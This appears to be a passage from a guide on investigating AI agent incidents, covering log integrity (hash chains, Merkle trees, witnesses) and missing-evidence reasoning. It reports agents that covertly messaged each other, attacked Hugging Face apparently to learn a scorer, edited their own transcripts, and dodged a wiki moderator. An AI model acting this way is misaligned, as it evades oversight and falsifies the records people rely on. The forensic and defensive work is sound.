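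Whoever first suffers the harm therefore often can't get the longest-lasting evidence. But more access to the model doesn't always lead to a better answer. A clinic with the full context from 3 March is better placed to judge whether the filter order was justified than a provider that has the weights but has deleted the context.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also call for model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between an action and the exact model, settings and retrieved data that produced it. Without this link, a black-box investigator has to assume that the model available for testing is the one that acted.

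### The traces one agent leaves

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that runs on its user's own machine. It takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and can run commands, use a browser and send emails. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a Linux virtual machine, saved an image of the disk after each of a series of actions, and compared the images to see which files had changed. Most of the evidence was in a hidden folder called .openclaw:

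| Location | Contents |
|---|---|
| agents/(name)/sessions | Transcripts with messages, reasoning, tool calls and results |
| openclaw.json and its backups | Current and earlier settings, including the model and permissions |
| workspace | The agent's standing instructions, notes about the user, and daily memory files |
| cron | Scheduled tasks and a history of their runs |
| subagents | Tasks the agent handed to helper agents |
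| /tmp/openclaw, outside the hidden folder | Logs of the program's activity |

When a conversation is deleted, OpenClaw removes it from the index and adds ".deleted" and the time to the transcript's file name, but leaves the contents on the disk.

The activity logs are much easier to lose. When OpenClaw starts, it deletes any that are more than 24 hours old. An examiner who launched it to look around could therefore destroy them, which is a good reason to work on a copy.

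These logs provide a check on the transcripts. Both record tool calls, so a call that appears in a log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript. In May, the clinic would probably have no logs left from 3 March to compare. If the model ran on the clinic's own computer, there might be another source. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) examined three programs for running models locally and recovered readable histories of users' prompts.

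Gruber and Hilgert couldn't fully reconstruct what the model had read, because OpenClaw doesn't store the assembled context. OpenClaw sometimes keeps a list of the memory files it added, but the list may show only their latest state. A transcript can show earlier versions of a file that the agent read or edited with its own tools, but not changes the user made directly. For some models, including Claude and Gemini, the provider had also supplied only summaries of the reasoning.

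The surviving records can be misleading. When OpenClaw hands work to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the instructions as coming from the "user". An examiner who didn't trace the instructions back could blame a person for something the main agent had written.

Running the agent again didn't reliably produce the same traces either. When asked to set a reminder, OpenClaw might create a scheduled task or edit a notes file. The principle that another examiner should get the same result can therefore apply to examining a disk image, but not to running the agent again. Gruber and Hilgert tested one version on one operating system and didn't examine memory or network traffic, which might have held some of the missing context.

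### Chaining the entries together

The chain of custody for the clinic's transcript begins on 12 May, ten weeks after the order. To show that nobody changed the transcript before then, the clinic would have needed a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to its entries detectable.

A simple way to build one is a hash chain. The hash of each entry is calculated from its text together with the hash of the entry before it. Real hashes are much longer, but with invented four-character ones, part of the purchase would look like this:

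| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:04, inventory shows 8 filters | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 10:05, A's page shows €28, out of stock | 5c1e | a90b |
| 3 | 10:14, ordered 40 filters from B | a90b | 37d4 |

If someone later changes entry 2 to "in stock", the reviewer who recalculates its hash will get e26f, which doesn't match the stored a90b. The forger could replace a90b with e26f, but entry 3 would still list a90b as its previous hash. Correcting that changes the hash of entry 3 from 37d4 to, say, 81c7.

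If the forger corrects all of this, the chain is consistent again, and nothing in the file reveals the change. The reviewer can detect it only with a copy of the original final hash, 37d4, stored where the forger couldn't reach it. The reviewer would also need that copy to detect that someone had cut entry 3 off the end, because the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

The clinic could send the latest hash to its accountant every hour, but someone could still change the 10:14 entry before the 11:00 message. Sending the hash as soon as the agent places an order would be safer.

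Another defence is to keep changing the secret key used to sign log entries. After each signature, the software calculates the next key from the current one and erases the old one. The calculation can't be reversed, so someone who breaks in during May can't sign a false entry with a March key. NovaFabric, the agent recorder described earlier, offers this as an experimental feature, according to Seyedkazemi Ardebili. Changing the key doesn't help if the forger already had access in March and copied the key then.

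### Proving one entry among a million

With a hash chain, it is hard for the clinic to prove a single entry without disclosing others. Suppose A's lawyer has the final hash and asks to check entry 2. The clinic has to supply every later entry so the lawyer can recalculate the rest of the chain. In a log of a million entries, that could mean disclosing nearly all of the clinic's business.

A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose there is a fourth entry, in which B confirms the order. The software calculates a hash for each entry, *h*₁ to *h*₄. It hashes *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to get *h*₁₂, and *h*₃ and *h*₄ to get *h*₃₄. It then hashes *h*₁₂ and *h*₃₄ together to get the root hash, which depends on all four entries.

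To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the clinic gives the lawyer the entry's text, *h*₁ and *h*₃₄. The lawyer calculates *h*₂ from the text, combines it with *h*₁ to get *h*₁₂, and combines that with *h*₃₄. If the result matches the root the lawyer already holds, entry 2 was in the log when the clinic calculated that root.

This proof takes two hashes for a log of four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Proving one entry among about a million (2²⁰) therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The other entries stay private as long as each includes a random number. Otherwise the lawyer could try to work out entry 1 by hashing guesses such as "inventory shows 1 filter" and "inventory shows 2 filters" until one matched *h*₁.

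A short proof covers only one entry. To check the whole log, NovaFabric recalculates the root from every stored hash, which takes about 1.9 seconds for a million entries. Seyedkazemi Ardebili dropped an earlier target of less than 0.2 seconds because a faster method would give a weaker guarantee.

Small design mistakes can also weaken a Merkle tree. In logs created before version 0.106, if the number of entries was odd, NovaFabric paired the last entry with a copy of itself. A log of three entries therefore had the same root as a log with the third entry repeated, so the root alone couldn't show whether the log contained one order from B or two identical ones. In logs created since then, the root also depends on the number of entries.

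### Timestamps and witnesses

The accountant's copy of the hash is useful only if people trust the accountant. A timestamp authority provides this service to anyone. The clinic sends it the root of the log, and it returns a signed statement containing that root and the time. The statement shows that the log existed by then, but not when the clinic wrote the entries or whether they are true, so a log timestamped on 10 March could contain a false entry written on 9 March.

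The reviewer also has to check who signed the timestamp. Seyedkazemi Ardebili points out that anyone can create a certificate for a timestamp authority and sign whatever time they like. NovaFabric therefore reports a timestamp as "unanchored" if the reviewer hasn't specified an authority they trust. Before version 0.107, a fault in NovaFabric's checks could let someone attach a genuine timestamp to different content.

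A dishonest clinic could keep two logs, get timestamps for both, and later produce whichever suited it. An outside witness can prevent this by storing the last root it signed and signing a new one only if the clinic proves that the new log extends the old one without changing it. If reviewers accept only roots that the same witness has signed, the clinic can't maintain two versions without the witness's help.

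Sardianos and colleagues give witnesses a larger role in HANSARD, their design for investigating AI agents. They assume that the parties under investigation produce the record and may falsify it. HANSARD's witnesses are separate programs that record every model call, tool call, message to another agent, memory write and delegated task. The witnesses keep their signing keys in protected hardware and continually publish the roots of their logs.

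Each witness also numbers its entries. If the filter purchase involved four tool calls and somebody removed the record of A's page, the numbers would jump from 1 to 3. The reviewer would know that an entry was missing, but not what it contained. Before the system starts, the organisation running it publishes a signed list of what it will record and which known routes it won't cover. A reviewer can then tell whether missing evidence was lost or never collected.

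In HANSARD, organisations publish only the roots and disclose the contents when the law requires it. They can keep hashes cheaply for years after deleting the data. If the provider deletes its copy of a model call but keeps the hashes, the clinic could still use those hashes to prove its own copy is genuine.

Sardianos and colleagues haven't built HANSARD, and they leave open whether a busy system could afford to record and check so much.

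### What a valid hash can't show

The clinic's log could be wrong about A's stock even if every hash, signature and timestamp in it is valid. If the scaffold picked up a hidden label and recorded "out of stock", the hash chain would preserve that mistake just as it would preserve a correct entry. A signature doesn't make the entry true either, and an agent that can use the key can sign a false one.

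The log could also be incomplete. If someone removes an entry after the witness has numbered it, the missing number reveals the removal. But a dishonest witness could ignore an event and give its number to the next one. A witness also cannot record events outside the channels it monitors.

Recorders can miss events without anyone being dishonest. When one of its parts fails, NovaFabric by default logs the error and lets the agent continue. A recording fault therefore doesn't stop the clinic's purchases, but some purchases may have incomplete records. For orders above a certain amount, the clinic might prefer the agent to stop until the recorder is working.

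### Who should keep the log?

An agent that can write to its own log can change what a reviewer later sees, whether by mistake, on an attacker's instructions or to hide something. The recorder should therefore have its own account, as the clinic's snapshots do, preferably on a separate machine. The agent should be able to add data there but not edit files, use the keys or switch the recorder off.

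An agent could add a link to the record that points to a private file elsewhere on the computer. If the recorder followed the link while preparing evidence for an auditor, it would copy the private file into the signed package. NovaFabric treats everything an agent leaves in the record as untrusted and refuses to export a record that contains such a link.

Moving the recorder protects the log from the agent but not from whoever runs the recorder. Sardianos and colleagues concede that if a dishonest party controls an organisation's logging, nobody can prevent falsification from inside that organisation. An outsider can only look for contradictions with records that other organisations hold. HANSARD therefore allows a finding to name a responsible party only when independent witnesses elsewhere support it.

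The police guide applies the same idea to phones. Williams recommends getting call records from the phone company rather than the phone, because they are likely to be more complete and their times are reliable. For the filter purchase, B should have a record of the order, the bank should have a record of the payment, and the model's provider should have a record of how many times the agent called the model. A's server log may show when the agent opened its page.

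Suppose A's log shows two visits, at 10:05 and 10:11, but the clinic's transcript shows only the first. The clinic's hashes could all be valid, because a hash chain can't reveal a visit that was never added to it. The second page might have shown the filters in stock, in which case the order from B at 10:14 would be hard to defend. Or the browser might have reloaded the page without passing it to the model. A's log is unlikely to settle this, since server logs usually record the address and time of a request but not the text of the page. A also has an interest in the result, so the reviewer should check a third party's records for signs of the second visit, such as an extra model call at 10:11.

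Comparing logs this closely requires knowing how far apart their clocks were. Brezinski and Killalea advise recording a computer's clock error when collecting evidence, but the error in March could have been different from the error in May. An event that appears in both logs gives a better estimate. If the clinic's log puts the order at 10:14 and B's puts it at 10:17, B's clock was probably about three minutes ahead of the clinic's.

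Two logs count as separate evidence only if they have separate sources. A second log that copies its entries from the scaffold will repeat the scaffold's errors. If the company that supplies the agent also runs the recorder, it may be tempted to hide faults in its own software. The clinic could ask the company to send it the latest root after every order. If the company then rewrote the log, the clinic could prove it.

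## What can investigators conclude when part of the record is missing?

A log can be genuine and still have gaps. Suppose the clinic's recorder failed for part of the morning of 3 March. The log still shows that the agent opened A's page at 10:05 and ordered from B at 10:14, but the text of A's page and the model's contexts and reasoning are gone. The reviewer has to use the surviving records to work out whether the agent saw an "out of stock" notice.

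Several teams faced this problem in 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked.

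Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the message store. The copy's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could trace how a plan spread between agents by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

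Some of the gaps arose because OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they broke into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI had also deactivated the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attackers, so the investigators couldn't resample it the way Anthropic resampled Mythos 5.

Other evidence was gone before the investigators arrived. On 6 July, after agents had overloaded the package store, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased all earlier messages. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. OpenAI attested that they weren't missing any critical steps, so the account of the ten days before the switch depends largely on OpenAI's word. Some agents had also altered parts of their own transcripts, affecting about 7% of those the investigators examined.

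OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

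### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see the real time, for example in a fresh reply from a website. They assumed the steps between two known times were evenly spaced. If the clinic's agent saw 10:03 at step 10 and 10:13 at step 30, this method would put step 14 at 10:05.

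To test the method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from the times around it. In about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But known times tend to cluster, so the tests are weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without any. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated ten of these, and all ten estimates were right to within a few minutes.

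Timestamp errors of a few minutes hardly matter in a timeline of a five-day attack, but they do matter when a reviewer needs to know whether an agent had read a warning 30 seconds before it acted. The reviewer can often answer that without timestamps, because a transcript preserves the order of an agent's own steps. If one agent quotes another's message, it must have done so after the other agent wrote it.

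### Measuring what is missing

Many transcripts had gaps because containers, the isolated workspaces in which agents run, were reset. A reset returned the workspace and the agent's memory to an earlier state, and the transcript lost the steps in between. Messages the agent had already posted stayed in the store. After one reset, an agent remarked in its reasoning on messages it had written but didn't remember sending.

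Because the messages survived separately, the investigators used them to measure how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one.

The investigators first tried this on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to their authors. OpenAI traced six with a more thorough search, and a larger test suggested that the set contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the name of the message store. With the larger set, the investigators corrected some misunderstandings. They had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that coordinated hundreds of others.

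With the larger set, they repeated the test on 100 new messages. For 93 of them, they found the exact step where an agent wrote the message. For another six, they found the agent but not the step, for example because the transcript broke off too early. One message had no identifiable author. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of these counts must be slightly off.) They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity.

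Even if all 100 sampled messages had had an author in the transcripts, this would have ruled out, at the usual 95% level, only a share of authorless messages larger than about 3%. If 3% of all messages had no author there, the chance of drawing 100 that all had one would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the largest plausible share after *n* checks without a miss is 3/*n*, so reducing it to 1% would take 300 messages.

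With one miss in 100, the limit rises to about 4.7%. The sample therefore only just supports "over 95%", and "well over" is a best guess. Finding the exact step for 93 of 100 messages is consistent with a true figure of 86% to 97%. The investigators also estimated separately that resets had erased 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message store. Their calculation had given 7.5%, which they considered too high. OpenAI removed their reasons from the report, so readers can't check the adjustment.

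A random sample is also likely to miss rare but important messages. If ten messages out of about 63,000 had been decisive, a sample of 100 would have a 1.6% chance of including even one. And the sample can't include messages that were never in the store, such as those the agents exchanged through files on outside services.

### Incidents found months later

Missing transcripts matter most when an investigator concludes that nothing else happened. OpenAI dates the break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but didn't detect suspicious activity in its own systems until 19 July. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, and that OpenAI had asked whether it was affected. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done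 so. OpenAI realised only then that its own agents were the attackers.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the results on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. They included a fourth incident, from January. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully wouldn't have revealed this incident, because its transcript wasn't among them.

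Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is good evidence that it covered enough transcripts but weaker evidence that it would detect every serious incident. A search that detected only half of such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like. Anthropic could learn more by adding transcripts of different kinds of invented incidents and counting how many the search found.

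METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents too. It will have an initial eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### When AI reads the logs

Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which was too much for people to read in full. Wijk and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in free credits. Its agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors.

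The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One attacker had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face, labeled to look like a routine test. An AI reader described this without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second reader thought that description might have made it sound too serious. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the analysis, and copies of it had made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators didn't catch it lying in the analysis, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

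Kirgis and colleagues advise choosing checks to suit the purpose of the search. When an event is rare, a person can easily check every hit, so the main danger is that the software misses cases. In the Hugging Face investigation, a search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits. Between three and six were real, and none of those agents warned anyone. The investigators could discard false hits by reading them, but they had no similar check for cases the search had missed.

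An AI reader can also give the right answer without any evidence for it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with 64 cases from a simulated bank. The bank's agents had cited records using codes such as "in-3", and two models acting as investigators had to identify those records. In 28 cases, the answer depended on a table linking codes to records, which the researchers withheld, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

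| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers without the table | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| Of these, answers that happened to be right | 22 | 12 |
| Correct, supported answers with the table | 24 of 28 | 21 of 28 |

An ordinary accuracy test would have counted the models' lucky guesses as correct. Asking a second model wouldn't reliably have exposed those guesses either, because in 11 cases both models made the same correct guess. A simple program that matched text and looked up codes handled all 64 cases correctly, including those where the right response was to decline to answer. Both models had their reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better.

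Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers, 22 (85%) were right. An investigator who knew that rate could fairly report any one of them as probable, but reporting all 26 as facts would introduce four errors that the investigator couldn't identify.

### Reconstructing events from outside

People outside the AI companies had no transcripts, so they relied on public traces. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses on request and publishes the results, in a report for the nonprofit Transluce titled *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. The researchers found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, including three attempts to hack public data providers. The activity went back to at least 6 March, well before the period that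 OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine.

The researchers rated their evidence as higher or moderate confidence, and linked only some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of such reports, marks some cases "Model and operator unknown". Public traces can show what an agent requested from a website, but they rarely show its instructions or reasoning.

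Many of these traces survived by luck. Fortune (2026) reported that agents had requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, writing their searches for crime data and one user's access key into a log that anyone could read. Other traces nearly disappeared when a moderator on a little-used German wiki, where agents had also gathered, deleted their posts as spam. Willison notes that when the agents noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Volunteers later found other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

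Investigators working from public traces find it especially hard to show that something didn't happen. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a follow-up report by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), reports no case "in these datasets" of agents obtaining non-public information, but an agent that took another route would have left no trace in those datasets. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours on public evidence of the same wave of activity. They couldn't rule out access to sensitive data, because some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible.

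The absence of a trace is evidence that an event didn't happen only if the event would probably have left one. The Hugging Face transcripts cover most of the agents' activity, so if many agents had warned a human, the search would probably have found at least one warning. There is no similar reason to expect that a search of the public record would find traces of events involving sensitive data.

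### Weighing explanations for the filter order

The clinic's reviewer should first ask whether the missing page matters to the question being investigated. The reviewer doesn't need it to check whether the order broke a spending cap, but it is relevant to whether the agent was right to pass over A.

The next step is to list the possible explanations and estimate how likely the surviving evidence would be under each. A's page may have read "out of stock", it may have failed to load properly, or it may have shown stock that the agent misread or ignored. Suppose the reviewer estimates the following from A's usual stock levels and the agent's other orders:

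| What the agent received | How often this happens | Chance it then buys from B | Chance A later denies a shortage | Chance given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Out of stock" | 5% | 90% | 50% | 37% |
| A page that failed to load | 2% | 50% | 100% | 17% |
| "In stock" | 93% | 3% | 100% | 46% |

The reviewer gets the last column by multiplying the other three figures in each row and scaling the results to add up to 100%. An "out of stock" notice would explain the order best, but such notices are rare, and A's denial makes one less likely. No explanation reaches 50%, so for now the right finding is that the cause cannot be determined.

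The reviewer should then look for records that the recorder's failure didn't affect. Suppose the company that supplies the agent finds that another local customer's agent opened A's page at 10:20 and received "out of stock". The reviewer might put the chance of finding this at 80% if the clinic's agent had received the same notice, 5% if its page had failed to load, and 2% if its page had shown the item in stock. These estimates would raise the probability that the clinic's agent received an "out of stock" notice from 37% to 94%.

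The reviewer should also check how much the result depends on rough estimates. If the agent ignores a cheaper supplier's stock 10% of the time rather than 3%, the probability that there was an "out of stock" notice is only 18% before considering the second transcript, but still 88% afterward. The estimate strongly affects the first probability but has much less effect once the independent trace is available.

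Different findings about the same order can have different grades:

| Question | Finding | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent buy 40 filters from B? | Yes, according to the clinic's, B's and the bank's records | Established |
| Did it receive an "out of stock" notice from A? | Yes, judging by the other customer's transcript | Probable |
| Was it justified in passing over A? | Yes, if it received the notice | Probable |
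| Did A actually have filters? | The evidence conflicts | Cannot be determined |

The last question remains unresolved because both agents use the same scaffold, which could have given them the same false notice. Each finding should list the evidence behind it, so that if A later produces a delivery record from 3 March, the reviewer can change the last finding without reopening the others.

### When a missing log counts against its keeper

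Courts sometimes assume that lost evidence was bad for whoever lost it, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith never produced them, so the judge told the jury to value them as if they were of the finest quality.

US federal courts are more cautious about electronic records. Under a rule in force since 2015, when someone loses data they should have kept for a lawsuit, the court may presume that the data was unfavourable to them only if they meant to keep it from the other side. If they were merely careless, the court can order only what is needed to repair any harm to the other side's case.

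A reviewer can reason the same way. If a provider deletes every customer's data after 30 days, the clinic's transcript would be gone whatever it contained, so its absence is not evidence about A's page. If the provider deleted only that transcript, a week after learning of the complaint, the deletion makes it much more likely that the contents were damaging.

Losing a record through carelessness is a reason to decide a dispute against someone, but not a reason to guess what the record contained. A company that promised to keep a record shouldn't benefit from the doubt it created by losing it. The promise, or a legal duty to keep the record, must have existed before the loss. Ezell and colleagues recommend which information developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request, but their recommendation alone doesn't bind anyone. A never promised the clinic that it would store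 old versions of its pages, so its failure to produce one from March shouldn't count against it.

OpenAI's package store is a harder case. When OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, it was already investigating how agents had gained control of it, so it had good reason to save a copy first. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that OpenAI meant to hide anything, and the attack on Hugging Face was still days away, so it would be unfair to assume that the lost messages were damaging. But OpenAI can't use their absence as evidence that nothing important happened before 6 July.

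For the filter order, suppose the company that supplies the agent had promised to keep every page the agent read, and to refund the difference when the agent wrongly passed over a cheaper supplier. Suppose also that the company lost A's page when a disk failed, and nobody has found another customer's transcript. The company should pay the €120 because it was responsible for keeping the page, but the clinic still wouldn't know whether the agent had made a mistake. If the clinic had run the recorder itself, it would bear the €120.

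## What should an agent record, and for how long?

The clinic's reviewer had to estimate probabilities because a recorder failed for part of one morning. Aviation regulators have spent decades deciding what aircraft must record, how to protect the recordings and how much time they should cover. Someone designing an agent's log can learn as much from the regulators' mistakes as from their successes.

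### Lessons from flight recorders

Large commercial aircraft carry two recorders, which the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. On newly built aircraft, the flight data recorder tracks at least 88 measurements, such as altitude, airspeed and heading. The voice recorder picks up the pilots' speech, radio calls, alarms and engine noise. The flight data show what the aircraft did, and the audio helps to show what the crew knew and intended. In an agent's log, the tool calls are like the flight data, and the context and reasoning are like the audio.

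An aircraft's two flight recorders are usually in the tail, where they are most likely to survive a crash. They can withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and half an hour at 1,100°C. Because they are separate devices, investigators can still have one recording if the other is lost.

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 near Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, but the voice recorder kept running. It could hold two hours of sound, after which it recorded over the oldest part. The NTSB found that the surviving audio began about 1 hour 20 minutes after the blowout. The airline's manual required crews to cut power to the recorders after an accident, but this crew didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late. The flight data recorder still held 68.25 hours of data, including the accident. Without audio of the blowout, investigators couldn't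 tell whether anything besides noise had stopped the captain and a flight attendant from hearing each other.

A serious crash usually cuts the power, which stops the cockpit recorder and preserves the audio, but after a safe landing the recorder keeps running and overwrites it. The NTSB lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that suffered from overwritten audio, including three in which it learned of the incident late. Most agents' mistakes are like the safe landings in that they don't stop old data from being overwritten. The filter order, for example, went through normally, and the clinic's systems kept replacing old data with new.

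FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), a rule from the US aviation regulator, raises the minimum recording length from 2 hours to 25. It covers airliners built since 16 May 2025, and smaller new aircraft from 2027 or 2029. A 2024 law also gives airlines until May 2030 to refit existing airliners. A 25-hour recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a 2-hour one, and sometimes almost nothing more. Even so, the US rule came more than seven years after the NTSB recommended it, and five years after Europe began requiring 25 hours on large new aircraft.

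Flight 1282 also shows why a record shouldn't depend on someone remembering to create it. Boeing workers opened the panel in the factory, but nobody created the required removal record, so no inspection took place that could have caught the missing bolts. An agent's scaffold should record every step automatically instead of relying on the model to note the steps it treats as important.

In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a similar device for robots, called an ethical black box. It would continuously record a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal status, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. A recorder can keep everything in a language model's context, which is a finite amount of text and images, while a robot's recorder can only sample the robot's surroundings.

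### What researchers ask developers to keep

Ezell and colleagues separate what every incident report should include from more sensitive material that companies should keep in case investigators ask for it. Each report would give the exact model and system version, settings such as the temperature and random seed, the tools and their versions, and a redacted activity log. If a tool's instructions are public, the report can link to an archived copy from the time of the incident.

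Companies would also keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, so an investigator could see where A's page changed on its way to the model. They would record changes to the model and scaffold, errors the tools returned, and how the agent got access to each tool, such as by using the customer's login or creating its own account. Ezell and colleagues derive this list from the causes an investigator would need to tell apart. They haven't tested whether having all these records improves investigators' findings.

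Nian and colleagues want an auditor to establish five things about an action: what happened, the circumstances, whether it was compliant, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. They ask developers to fill in an Auditability Card that states how their system supports all five and what happens if logs go missing. In one of their examples, a log shows that an agent sent an email, but not that a policy check had blocked an earlier version or that a person approved the rewritten one.

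Solozobov warns against the "container fallacy", the assumption that a record is sufficient because it exists. For example, a firewall log can show that a system allowed a command without showing what the command did to a database. Solozobov's Decision Evidence Maturity Model is a method for checking, for one question about one decision, how well the evidence covers each of seven fields, such as the inputs, the policy that applied and the state afterwards.

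Solozobov applied the method to public accounts of three incidents, including the Replit and DataTalks.Club deletions, and each scored 4 out of 7, or 57.1%. The accounts fully covered who acted and what they did. They partly covered the inputs and the resulting state, for half a point each, and didn't include the policy or the limits on the agent's actions. Nobody could read the model's reasoning, but Solozobov still gave this seventh field a full point because the method replaces it with a description of what the agent could see and was allowed to do. The public accounts lacked much of that description too, and without that point the score would be 3 out of 7, or 43%. Solozobov presents the figures as a demonstration of the method and hasn't checked them against independent judgements.

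The card describes a system in general, so the clinic could use it to compare suppliers before choosing an agent. Solozobov's method is better for finding out whether a particular record would be enough. The method has five levels, and an organisation's weakest relevant field sets its overall level. Reaching the top two levels requires regularly testing records against real questions. The clinic could run such a test by placing a small trial order and asking someone who wasn't involved to explain the order from the record alone.

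### A minimum record

For the filter purchase, eight fields would cover the questions that a reviewer is likely to ask:

| Field | What the clinic would save | Question it answers | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact context | The full input to all four model calls | What information did the model have? | Whether "out of stock" reached the model |
| Tool results as received | A's and B's server responses, before conversion to text | Did the scaffold alter a page? | The difference between a supplier's error and a scaffold fault |
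| State version | The inventory entry showing 8 filters, and the version of the approved-supplier list | Which records did the agent rely on? | March's stock count, once the clinic updates it |
| Model and scaffold versions | Their exact names, versions and settings | Can anyone rerun the same system? | Whether a different result in May comes from an upgrade |
| Permissions | The spending limit, who set it, and whether it was valid at 10:14 | Was the agent allowed to place this order? | The difference between an accepted order and an authorised one |
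| Reasoning | "A is out of stock, so I'll use B" | What reason did the model give? | A stated reason to test against the other evidence |
| Clock | A's page at 10:05 and the order at 10:14, with any known clock error | What happened first? | A reliable way to match the log with B's and the bank's |
| Outcome | B's confirmation of 40 filters for €1,240, and any failed attempts | What did the action do? | Failed orders from A, or a duplicate order from B |

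If the clinic could keep only one field, it should keep the exact context, including any instructions that the provider adds on its own servers. The agent's reasoning is also worth keeping, because investigators at Anthropic and UK AISI learned a great deal by comparing reasoning with other evidence, although Solozobov would leave it out of the assessment as unreadable. Even an encrypted block of reasoning may be worth saving, since the provider might later agree to decrypt it.

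The clinic should store the outcome in a separate file, so that a reviewer can judge the order before learning how it turned out.

### How much space a long run takes

The filter purchase needed only four model calls, but some runs have hundreds. Each call usually repeats the whole conversation so far, so saving every context in full stores the same text many times. Suppose a run has 200 steps, the first context contains 10,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000, and a token takes up 4 bytes. The contexts then contain:

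200 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 199) = 41.8 million tokens

If an agent's context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each of 200 steps, saving the full context at every step takes about 167 megabytes, at four bytes per token. Saving the first context and then only what each step adds takes 10,000 + 200 × 2,000 = 410,000 tokens, or about 1.6 megabytes. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple the space needed for full contexts and double the space needed for the additions.

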